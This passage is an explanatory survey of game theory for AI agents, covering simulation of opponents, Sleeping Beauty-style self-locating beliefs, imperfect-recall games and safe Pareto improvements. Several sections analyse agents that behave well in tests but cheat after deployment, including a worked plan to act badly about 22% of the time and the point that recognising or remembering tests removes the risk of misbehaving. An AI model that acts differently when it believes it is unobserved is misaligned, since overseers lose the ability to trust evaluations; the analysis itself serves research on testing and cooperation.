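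So Bob gets nothing because he can randomise. He would do better if he could first prove that his program uses no hidden source of randomness, because Alice could then predict it exactly.

Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players in a broad class of games. In these games, the simulated player sees the other's move before making its own, and must choose a response such that no other response would be better for both players. They also prove that determining whether this kind of simulation helps is NP-hard in general.

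It can help if Alice has a safer way to trust. In one example, full trust earns each side $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates but costs Alice $100,000 if it defects. Partial trust earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs Alice only $25,000 if it defects. If the robot cooperated less than about 88% of the time, Alice would switch from full to partial trust, which would hurt Bob. He therefore has a reason not to go below 88%, where full trust is still worth about $5,900 to Alice on average. If simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which both sides profit. Bob usually submits the 88% robot but occasionally submits one that always defects, and Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes chooses partial trust without simulating.

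The safer option has to reduce Alice's risk proportionally more than it reduces her gain. Sending $5 instead of $10 in the original trust game wouldn't help, because it would halve both.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the simulated player needs privacy, both players may do better if the simulation can't predict random choices. For example, if Bob's program picks its password at random, Alice can simulate the program to check how it behaves without learning the password.

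### Simulating the whole encounter

Both agents could watch a simulation of their interaction before they act, instead of one agent inspecting the other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that takes both agents' code, runs their Prisoner's Dilemma, and shows them the result.

A single simulation does not produce cooperation. The real agents have seen a simulation and the simulated agents haven't, so the real agents know they are real. No later choice depends on theirs, so they defect. The simulated agents have no reason to cooperate either, because the real agents will defect whatever the simulated agents do.

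The device works if the simulated agents can use it too. Each time agents are about to play, the device runs a simulation with probability *p*. The agents in that simulation may first watch a simulation of their own, and so on. Eventually the device doesn't run another simulation, and the agents at the deepest level act without seeing one. The agents one level up see those actions and then act, and this repeats at each level until the real agents choose. Only the real agents' choices earn points, and the simulated agents care only about those points.

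Suppose everyone cooperates unless they have seen a defection at a deeper level. An agent that has seen only cooperation can't tell whether it is real. On most accounts of what it should believe, the probability that it is real is 1 − *p*. If it is real, defecting gains it 1 point in the running game. If it is simulated, the agents above will see the defection and defect as well, so its real counterpart will get 1 point instead of 3. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

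2*p* ≥ 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* ≥ 1/3.

The discount factor has the same threshold when two players meet repeatedly. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the match is exact for any game and any number of players. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real encounter to the last. The real encounter comes after exactly *k* simulated rounds with probability *p*^*k*(1 − *p*), and a repeated game with discount factor *p* gives its rounds the same relative weights. Every combination of strategies therefore earns the same expected payoffs in both settings, once payoffs are put on the same scale.

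The device also has the weaknesses of repeated games. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and so do lopsided deals, such as one in which an agent must accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice because both sides would have to agree to use it, and neither would agree if it expected to end up worse off. This is a good reason to think neither side will lose by using it, but one side could still take nearly all of the gain.

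A fixed limit on the number of simulations would also undermine cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that had seen the maximum number would know they were real, and cooperation would unravel just as it does when players know which round is the last. The limit has to be uncertain, as it would be if a human operator had to start each simulation and might lose patience at any point.

Cooper and colleagues' programs achieve much the same result without a central device, but they need shared random numbers. Someone must run the device honestly, and Kovarik and colleagues suggest a trusted third party, or perhaps cryptographic methods that would let the players run the simulation together.

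The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real encounter. Kovarik and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle for software, because an AI agent perceives its surroundings only through a stream of bits, and a simulation can supply the same bits. The practical difficulty depends on the task. Suppose Alice and Bob would each give more to a charity if the other did too. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and each gives her a program that reads the donations from the deeper simulations and outputs a number. If Cecile's computer is secure, neither program can tell whether its number will be the real donation. But if the agents had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems, including everything the agents could look up there.

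## What should an agent believe when it may be a copy or a simulation?

An agent that can't tell a simulation from reality still has to judge how likely it is to be in each. It may know exactly how its world works, including how often its partner runs simulations, and be unsure only about which agent it is. Philosophers use the term *self-locating beliefs* for beliefs about which copy one is, or about when or where one is. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this uncertainty with the question of whether humans live in a simulation. Finding out that we do would change our whole picture of the world, not only our beliefs about our place in it.

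Self-locating beliefs are hard to assign even in very simple cases, and philosophers have disagreed about one such case for more than twenty years.

### A car that forgets

Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the problem with a car. A human drives it, but an AI wakes up and takes over in an emergency, such as the driver falling asleep. Half of all drivers are good and have one emergency while they own the car, and the other half are bad and have two. The AI keeps no record of emergencies, perhaps to spare drivers embarrassment or higher insurance premiums, so it can't tell a first waking from a second. When it wakes up, how likely is it that its driver is good?

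This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to philosophers in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. When she wakes on Tuesday, she doesn't remember waking on Monday.

*Halfers* say the probability of a good driver is 1/2. They argue that waking gives the AI no evidence about the driver, because it knew from the start that it would wake at least once, whoever was driving. *Thirders* say the probability is 1/3, because 100 good drivers and 100 bad ones would produce 100 wakings with good drivers and 200 with bad ones, and the AI can't tell which of the 300 wakings it is in.

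Both answers have awkward consequences. A thirder moves from 1/2 to 1/3 on waking, even though it was certain beforehand that it would wake. Halfers have trouble with irrelevant information, as Conitzer (2015) explains in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, using a variant by Michael Titelbaum. Suppose a bad driver has two emergencies, with a dashboard light that is red at one and blue at the other, in random order. A good driver has one emergency, and the light is equally likely to be either colour. There are four equally likely cases, and seeing red rules out only the good driver with a blue light. A standard halfer gives the three remaining cases 1/3 each, so the probability of a good driver falls to 1/3. Seeing blue would have the same effect, although the colour is irrelevant to whether the driver is good. John Pittard objected to this result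 and suggested that halfers find another way of assigning probabilities. Conitzer describes one that would keep the answer at 1/2, by treating the present waking as a random draw from the wakings that actually happen.

Halfers also disagree about what to believe after learning that this is the first waking. Before that, a halfer assigns probability 1/2 to a good driver and 1/4 to each of a bad driver's two wakings. Ruling out the second waking raises the probability of a good driver to 2/3. *Double halfers* reject this update and stay at 1/2.

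### Why betting does not settle it

A natural way to settle the dispute is to compare the decisions each belief leads to, since a wrong probability should lead to bad choices. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer describes how this works. We add a decision to the story, work out what each belief would recommend, and then ask whether that choice is reasonable, considering the scenario as a whole.

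Suppose that at every waking the AI may take a bet that wins *x* if the driver is good and loses 1 if the driver is bad. An AI that planned ahead would expect to lose 2 if the driver is bad, because it would bet twice. Always accepting earns *x*/2 − 1 on average, so the AI should accept if *x* is at least 2.

When the AI wakes, whether it should accept the bet depends on its decision theory as well as its belief. An AI using CDT considers only the current bet. An AI using EDT treats accepting now as evidence that it also accepts at its other waking, if there is one, because it has exactly the same information both times. It therefore counts the loss twice.

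| Decision theory | Probability of a good driver | Expected gain from accepting | Accepts if *x* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/3 | *x*/3 − 2/3 | 2 |
| EDT | 1/2 | *x*/2 − 2 × 1/2 | 2 |
| CDT | 1/2 | *x*/2 − 1/2 | 1 |
| EDT | 1/3 | *x*/3 − 2 × 2/3 | 4 |

An agent must count the second waking exactly once when it evaluates the bet. A causal thirder counts it in the probability, and an evidential halfer counts it in the payoff. A causal halfer doesn't count it at all, so at *x* = 1.5 it accepts every time and loses an average of 0.25 per driver. An evidential thirder counts it in both the probability and the payoff, so at *x* = 3 it rejects a bet that would gain an average of 0.5 per driver.

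The bet therefore rules out two combinations but neither belief on its own. Christopher Hitchcock's argument against halfers has the same limitation. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 15 for a ticket worth 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, she can pay 10 for a ticket worth 20 if it lands heads. A causal halfer considers every ticket fairly priced. If she buys them all, she pays 25 and gets back 20 if the coin lands heads, or pays 35 and gets back 30 if it lands tails, so she loses 5 either way. Philosophers call this a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent would accept separately but that together guarantee a loss.

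An evidential halfer avoids the Dutch book by refusing the second ticket, because she expects it either to win her 10 or to lose her 20. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this response to defend halfers, arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem. A thirder can equally well keep CDT. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that halfers who use evidential decision theory and thirders who use CDT are both safe from Dutch books if the agent has the same information at every waking.

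A Dutch book is evidence of irrationality only if the seller knows no more than the buyer. Hitchcock made this point with an unfair example. Beauty, a thirder, pays 15 on Sunday for a ticket worth 30 on heads, then 20 on Monday for a ticket worth 30 on tails, and is sure to lose 5. But this works only if someone makes sure she gets the second offer only on Monday. If she knew this, the offer would tell her what day it was, and she would refuse. One way to make the test fair is to have the seller go to sleep and lose his memory along with her.

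### A case against evidential reasoners

Conitzer found a fair Dutch book that works against evidential decision theorists, whether halfers or thirders. In his version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and sees only the colour of her room. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. All four combinations are equally likely.

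Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Then, whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if Tuesday's room is *not* grey.

| Monday's room, Tuesday's room | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Second bet on Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
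| Second bet on Tuesday | not offered | +9 | +9 | not offered |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Everyone takes the first bet, which costs 20 and is worth 21 on average. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, three combinations remain. Halfers and thirders should agree on 1/3 for each, because every combination has two wakings and only one of them is in a white room. Under CDT, the second ticket is worth 2/3 × 33 = 22, so she refuses to pay 24. Under EDT, accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she would also accept in a black one, since the two situations are symmetric. She expects to gain 18 with probability 2/3 and lose 24 with probability 1/3, for an average gain of 4. She accepts, and is certain to lose 2 across the two bets.

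Her mistake comes from a biased sample. She counts what she would do in black rooms, but seeing a white room rules out the combination of black and grey, the only one where betting in a black room loses money. From Sunday's perspective, always taking the second bet loses 3 on average.

An evidential decision theorist could deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about choices in black rooms. Conitzer finds this hard to accept. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. Beauty might have a special reason to think that colour affects her decisions, but the argument requires only one version of the story in which she has none. It also works if she is only 99% sure that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

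The argument also works without forgetting. Conitzer replaces the forgetful Beauty with two psychological twins, one for white rooms and one for black, who bet from a joint account and lose money in the same way. The argument is therefore relevant to copies of an AI agent that work for the same owner in slightly different circumstances. It doesn't undermine the evidential case for cooperating with an exact copy that has the same information, and Conitzer allows that EDT might survive in a restricted form. An agent could avoid the loss by choosing a policy on Sunday and keeping to it, but it would then no longer be basing each decision on the evidence its choice provides at the time.

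Oesterheld and Conitzer later asked which combinations of belief and decision theory are compatible with the best plan an agent could have made in advance. They found that an agent following that plan never sees a reason to depart from it if it combines CDT with a general form of thirding, or EDT with a general form of double halving. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates and proves this result.

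The theorem's version of EDT treats a choice as evidence only about decisions made with exactly the same information. In the white room, Beauty would then assign probability 2/3 to gaining 9 and 1/3 to losing 24, an expected loss of 2, so she would refuse. The theorem therefore relies on the restriction that Conitzer called unappealing. The restriction makes EDT safe to use, but the theorem doesn't explain why a reasoner who takes correlations seriously should ignore an obvious one.

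### The absent-minded driver

Another puzzle shows how an agent can seem to disagree with its own plan. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. He has to take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first.

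If he can't randomise, the best he can do is keep driving and get 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks there is an even chance that it is the second, so leaving seems to be worth 2. He knew he would reach an exit, so he has learned nothing new, yet he now wants to change his plan. But if he is the sort of driver who leaves at an exit, this must be the first one, so he should drive on, and the same reasoning starts again.

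Randomising improves the plan. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give 1.25.

Once he is on the road, the driver may no longer agree with this plan. Under the plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so if he is a thirder, he assigns probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. If he follows CDT, he considers changing only his action at the exit where he is now.

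- If he leaves now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second. On average this is 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- If he continues now from the first exit, he will follow the plan at the second, which is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. On average this is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. An evidential double halfer has no reason to abandon it either, because he maximises the same formula as he did in the bar. He assumes that any new probability he chose would apply at both exits, and reaching an exit doesn't change how likely he thinks each kind of trip is.

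Piccione and Rubinstein first found a conflict because they combined these views. They kept the thirder's belief of 3/5 but let the driver choose a new probability of continuing at this exit and any later one, and he would then choose 1/3. A choice that changes what he does later but not what he did earlier fits neither theory. Piccione and Rubinstein also showed that the conflict disappears if the driver treats himself at each exit as a separate self and takes the other self's behaviour as given, as in the causal calculation above.

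The driver expects 1.6 on the road, although the plan is worth only 4/3, because a thirder gives more weight to trips that reach more exits. Both trips with a positive payoff reach two exits, while the disastrous trip reaches only one.

### Games with forgetful players

A player has *imperfect recall* if it may forget what it knew or did. It is *absent-minded* if it may also face the same decision twice without being able to tell. For a long time, game theorists mostly left such players out of their theories. People forget unpredictably, which makes them hard to model, but designers can decide exactly what an AI agent forgets. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may be willing to tell it their HIV status only if it deletes what it learns about anyone it rejects. Forgetting can also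 save computation. The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker used simplified versions of the game in which players forget unimportant details.

A team with a shared goal and poor communication is in a similar position to a forgetful agent, and so is a program with copies on many people's phones, because one member or copy must act without knowing what another has seen.

There are three standards for a good strategy in these games. The strictest requires the best plan, as judged before the game starts. In an *EDT equilibrium*, the agent can't gain by changing its action at one decision point every time it reaches that point. In a *CDT equilibrium*, it can't gain by changing its action a single time. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best plan is always an EDT equilibrium, and that every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium.

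Their main example separates all three. An agent chooses Left, Stop or Right. Stop ends the game. Right leads to a final choice between X and Y, where the agent doesn't remember how it got there. Left leads to a second choice among the same three options, which the agent can't distinguish from the first, and this time only Right leads to the final choice. The agent gets 5 for the sequence Left, Right, X and 1 for Right, Y. It gets 0 for every other sequence.

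| Strategy | Expected payoff | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop; X if it gets that far | 0 | yes | no | no |
| Right, then Y | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Left or Right with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that always stops can't gain by pressing something else once, because winning the prize takes two different moves. An evidential reasoner sees that randomising on every visit would help, but it can still keep choosing Right and Y, because it would have to change both decisions together to do better. So the combinations of belief and decision theory that survive the betting arguments never give an agent a reason to abandon the best plan, but they don't guarantee that it finds one.

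Finding the best plan is NP-hard, even if the agent is never absent-minded (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025, *Simplifying imperfect recall games*). Quick methods exist for *A-loss recall*, in which everything the agent forgets can be traced back to its own past actions. Gimbert and colleagues extend these methods to games that they can turn into this form by reordering the agent's actions.

The weaker standards are easier to meet. A CDT equilibrium is a point where no small change to the agent's probabilities produces a first-order gain, so a program can look for one by repeatedly adjusting a strategy in the direction that improves it. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises what is known about how hard each task is.

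| Standard | One agent, very high precision | One agent, moderate precision | Several players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, or Nash equilibrium | NP-complete | NP-complete | may not exist; deciding whether it does is probably harder than NP |
| EDT equilibrium | no quick method known | quick if each decision has few options | may not exist; equally hard to decide |
| CDT equilibrium | no quick method known, but probably easier than for EDT | quick | always exists; no quick method known |

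Lambert, Marple and Shoham proved in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018) that every finite game has an equilibrium of the causal kind. But a game may have no Nash equilibrium if players forget. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a forgetful penalty taker, who picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, without remembering the first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match. If the shooter favours one side, the goalkeeper jumps that way, and the shooter then wants to switch. If both players choose sides at random, the shooter's two choices differ half the time, so the shooter would do better to settle on one side. No pair of strategies is therefore stable. The shooter could match the two choices and stay unpredictable by tossing a coin in advance, but only if the shooter could remember how it landed.

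These problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 61 test problems, the largest with millions of possible positions. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver that guarantees the best plan when it finishes, finished on only 28% of them. Methods that look for CDT equilibria did far better, especially *regret matching*, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far and has been central to poker programs. One version of it reached an equilibrium on 90% of the problems, compared with 72% for standard gradient descent. In the listed cases where Gurobi established the best possible value, these methods achieved it too. However, they don't guarantee the best plan, and the researchers also constructed a problem in which all of them settle on an arbitrarily bad strategy.

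### How much memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an agent gains from perfect memory as the ratio of its payoff with perfect memory to its payoff without it. For an agent acting alone and following its best plan, this ratio is never below 1, because the agent could always ignore what it remembers.

Forgetting can lower an agent's best achievable payoff only through absent-mindedness or chance. As an example of absent-mindedness, suppose an agent must choose left five times and then right five times, but forgets everything after each move. With memory it always succeeds. Without memory it can do no better than toss a coin each time, which succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. As an example of chance, suppose an agent sees a random number from 1 to 10, enters it once, forgets it, and must then enter it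 again. It succeeds only a tenth of the time. Without absent-mindedness or chance, forgetting does not lower the payoff, because the agent can choose a fixed sequence of moves beforehand.

When other players are involved, an agent's perfect memory can hurt everyone. In Berker and colleagues' example, Alice considers giving her savings to an investment bot, which she first tests in a free trial. The bot gets 2 if it behaves honestly throughout, 3 if it steals the money after the trial, and 0 if it tries to cheat during the trial. A bot that remembers the trial will behave honestly until it has the money and then steal it. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, so both get nothing. A bot that can't tell the trial from the real investment must behave the same way in both. If it is honest with probability *h* each time, its expected payoff is *h*(2*h* + 3(1 − *h*)) = 3*h* − *h*², which is highest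 when *h* is 1, so the bot is always honest and Alice can trust it.

A designer might therefore want to choose carefully what an agent remembers, but this is hard too. Berker and colleagues prove that computing the value of perfect memory and deciding how best to use a limited amount of extra memory are both NP-hard, even for an agent acting alone.

### An agent that may be in its partner's simulation

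The bot's free trial could just as well be a simulation. Suppose a partner simulates an agent once with probability 1/2, and makes a deal with the real agent unless the simulated one cheats. The real agent gets 1 from an honest deal and *T* from cheating, and the simulated agent cares only about what the real one gets.

Suppose an agent that plans to be honest now has to act. If it is a thirder, it considers three possibilities equally likely: it is real and the partner never simulated it, it is the simulation, or it is real and the partner has already simulated it. It therefore thinks it is real with probability 2/3. Under CDT, cheating once is worth 2*T*/3, so the agent stays honest if *T* is at most 1.5, which is exactly the range in which honesty is the best plan. A causal halfer gives 1/2 to the first possibility and, if it splits the rest evenly, 1/4 to each of the others. It thinks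 it is real with probability 3/4, so it wants to cheat when *T* is above 4/3. At *T* = 1.4, for example, it would cheat even though honesty is the best plan.

Running more simulations can deter an agent from cheating for a larger payoff. If the partner always runs *n* simulations first, a thirder that plans to be honest believes it is real with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and honesty is the best plan as long as *T* is at most *n* + 1. Nine simulations are therefore enough to keep the agent honest when cheating yields ten times the payoff of honesty.

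The same reasoning can change what a causal decision theorist does in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by running one simulation of the agent, a causal thirder thinks there is an even chance that it is that simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich, an even chance of causing this outweighs an even chance of giving up $1,000. The argument does not apply if the predictor relies on, say, a personality test instead of a simulation.

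If a tester runs too few simulations, an agent's best plan can still include acting badly some of the time. In an example from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an agent gets 10 for acting badly after deployment and 1 for acting well. The tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and, if it does, runs a second with the same probability. It rejects the agent if it acts badly in any simulation. The agent's best plan is to act well about 55% of the time, which gives an expected payoff of about 2.4. It then passes the tests about 48% of the time and acts badly after deployment in about 22% of all cases. Without tests it would act badly every time, so testing prevents most of the harm. But this plan does slightly more harm than always acting badly, which would pass only when no simulation was run and so do harm in 20% of cases. Always acting badly has an expected payoff of 2 and is also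 a CDT equilibrium here, so a causal reasoner that starts there may never find the better plan.

These calculations all assume that the agent can't recognise a test. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could, and it reduced emissions only when it detected one. The calculations also assume that the agent forgets earlier tests. In the last example, an agent that remembered two simulations would know that the next decision was real, and would act badly without any risk.

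## How can agents settle on a good outcome when many are stable?

Repetition, readable source code and simulation can all make cooperation stable, but they leave many other outcomes stable too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they can at least agree on which stable outcome to hope for. In many other conflicts, each side prefers a different stable outcome.

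### Two favourites and a crash

The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each must either dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In two of the equilibria, one driver dares and gets 5 while the other swerves and gets 1. In a third, each dares with probability 1/6, which makes daring and swerving equally good for the other, and each gets 8/3 on average.

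If each driver expects the equilibrium it likes best, both dare and each gets −9, even though each made the best choice given what it expected.

The folk theorems don't help the drivers choose an outcome. A driver's minimax value is 1, because it can always swerve, so the folk theorem for program games allows payoffs of 5 and 1, 1 and 5, and every split of 6 points in between. Suppose each owner submits a program that cooperates only with an identical text, and writes its own favourite outcome into that program. The texts differ, so each program punishes the other as harshly as it can, by daring, and they crash.

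The drivers could try to agree beforehand. For example, a fair coin toss over who swerves would give each of them 3 on average. But a driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability above 6/7 expects more than 3 from daring, so has no reason to agree to the toss. A driver with lower expectations may pretend to have high ones to get better terms.

Finding a good equilibrium is also computationally hard, even if one designer controls both players. In a two-player game, finding some Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note, while finding the best one is NP-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists. Nobody knows a fast method for the hardest of them, but computer scientists generally think they are easier than NP-hard problems. Most AI research has aimed to find any equilibrium rather than a good one, partly because popular benchmarks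 are two-player games of pure conflict, where all equilibrium strategies are equally good.

### Learners that anticipate each other

Standard learning algorithms often end in mutual defection, even in repeated games where cooperation is also an equilibrium. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and his co-authors tried to change this with a method called learning with opponent-learning awareness. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy as if the other player's strategy were fixed. A learner using their method also estimates how its own adjustment will affect what the other player learns next. It can come to favour strategies that reward cooperation because these teach the other player to cooperate.

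Letcher and co-authors followed in 2019 with a version meant to converge more reliably. The 2026 experiments by Weis and colleagues, in which agents learned to cooperate by training against varied partners, continue this line of work. Most of this work concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both learners gain if they teach each other to cooperate. It is less clear that the approach helps in Chicken, where each learner gains by teaching the other to be the one who swerves.

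### Improving a game that nobody can predict

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) accept that there is no agreed way to pick an equilibrium, and ask whether players can improve the outcome of a game without knowing what the outcome would otherwise have been.

In the main example of "Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing", two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

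| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so having an army is better whatever the other country does. That leaves the top left quarter of the table, which is a game of Chicken. Each parliament hands the decision to a commission of experts it trusts. But even if the experts are brilliant strategists, both commissions may demand the desert, which leads to war.

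The parliaments can do better by changing their instructions together. They tell the commissions to raise no army and to choose only between demanding and refraining. They also tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as worth −3 to each side, perhaps by tying the commissions' pay to that figure. The commissions then face the same payoffs as in the armed game. If they would have gone to war, they now make rival demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before.

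The false value of −3 is essential. If the commissions used the unarmed clash's true value of 1, each would do best to demand the desert whatever the other did. Both would then demand it and clash, so a country that would have got 2 by default would get only 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI), because it leaves every player at least as well off however the original game would have gone. They rely on two assumptions about the commissions:

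- They never choose dominated actions, and removing those actions doesn't affect how they play the rest of the game.
- Once no dominated actions remain, they play games of the same structure alike. Two games have the same structure if one turns into the other when we rename the actions and, for each player, multiply all payoffs by a positive number and add a constant.

The second assumption is plausible because rescaling a player's payoffs in this way doesn't change which gambles the player prefers.

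The countries can accept the new instructions without agreeing about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Aliceland is sure it would have won the desert, and Bobbesia is just as sure of the opposite. No division of the desert would satisfy both, but each can check all four outcomes and see that the new instructions never leave it worse off. Neither parliament needs to know how often each outcome would occur or how much it would gain on average. If the commissions played the symmetric equilibrium, for example, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, war would break out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

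Neither country can safely change its instructions alone, since an unarmed country loses badly to an armed one. So each country's new instructions must apply only if the other country has given matching ones, as in a program game. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be a program equilibrium if the default guarantees each player at least its minimax value.

In some games, one side's commitment is enough. Suppose two robots share a resource that robot 2 manages. By default, robot 1 tries to steal it and robot 2 guards it tightly, which slows them both down. The robots must also choose between two projects, and each owner prefers a different one. Owner 1 forbids robot 1 to steal, and tells it to value each outcome as it would have valued the matching outcome with theft and guarding. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. The robots still have the same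 conflict over projects, but whatever they choose, owner 2 gets 1 point more and owner 1 gets 1 or 2 more.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a related idea, *surrogate goals*, which is meant to defuse threats. An agent gives its successor a new aversion, say to some harmless symbol, that is slightly stronger than the successor's concern for what the agent originally cared about. Anyone who wants to extort the successor then does better to threaten it with the symbol. If the successor gives in to such threats as often as it would have to real ones, the extortioner has almost no reason to demand more, and carrying out a threat destroys nothing of value.

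### Comparing games without solving them

An outsider can use the same reasoning to decide which game other people should play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) compares three versions of Chicken. Removing a dominated action turns the first version into the second. Doubling every payoff in the second and adding 4 produces the third. By the two assumptions, Alice and Bob would play all three the same way, and each outcome of the third is better for both of them than the matching outcome of the first. An outsider who wants them to do well should therefore choose the third, without having to predict who would swerve.

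Checking whether one game is certain to turn out better than another is computationally hard (co-NP-complete) under arbitrary assumptions about how the games' outcomes relate. But for a natural class of assumptions, which includes the two above, linking comparisons step by step efficiently finds every such improvement. Designers of auctions or other market rules could use this method to compare designs without assuming that participants will reach the best or worst equilibrium.

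### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

Delegation requires each side to see that the other's representative really values outcomes as instructed, which is hardly possible when the people making the decision have a stake in it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* instead studies commitments that anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players do. Courts could enforce these commitments, or players could keep them to protect their reputations.

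One such commitment uses a *token game*, in which the players write words on slips of paper and reveal them at the same time. The words mean nothing in themselves, but the players have promised to take particular actions in the real game depending on which words appear. If the promise involves chance, a public source of random numbers lets everyone check the draw.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken in which driver 2 has a third option, Concede. If driver 2 concedes, driver 1 gets 8 and driver 2 gets 0, whatever driver 1 does. Driver 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by the first assumption it never concedes, and the drivers face ordinary Chicken.

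The promises turn each payoff *v* from ordinary Chicken into 0.5*v* + 2.5:

| Words on the slips (driver 1, driver 2) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays it 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays it 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays it 4 |
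| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |

The token game has the same structure as Chicken, so by the second assumption the drivers write down whatever they would have done on the road. No outcome is worse for either driver than it was before, and most are better.

The drivers could also skip the slips, have driver 2 concede every time, and split the 8 points equally. But a driver who is confident of getting 5 would turn down 4. In the token game that driver still expects 5, and if it is wrong, it gets −2 instead of −9.

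The drivers can't simply remove the remaining risk of a real crash, even though it looks wasteful. If two slips reading "Dare" led to a harmless result, writing "Dare" would become more attractive than daring was in the original game. The token game would then no longer have the structure of Chicken, and the argument that nobody loses would fail.

If the promises may involve chance, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a working token game exists. By contrast, finding an SPI is NP-complete when players can only change their representatives' instructions or give up actions.

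### Burning, paying and betting

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider other promises players might make, such as destroying some of their own payoff, which economists call burning money. This can help because an improvement has to keep the structure of the original game, and an available outcome may give one player too high a payoff to fit that structure.

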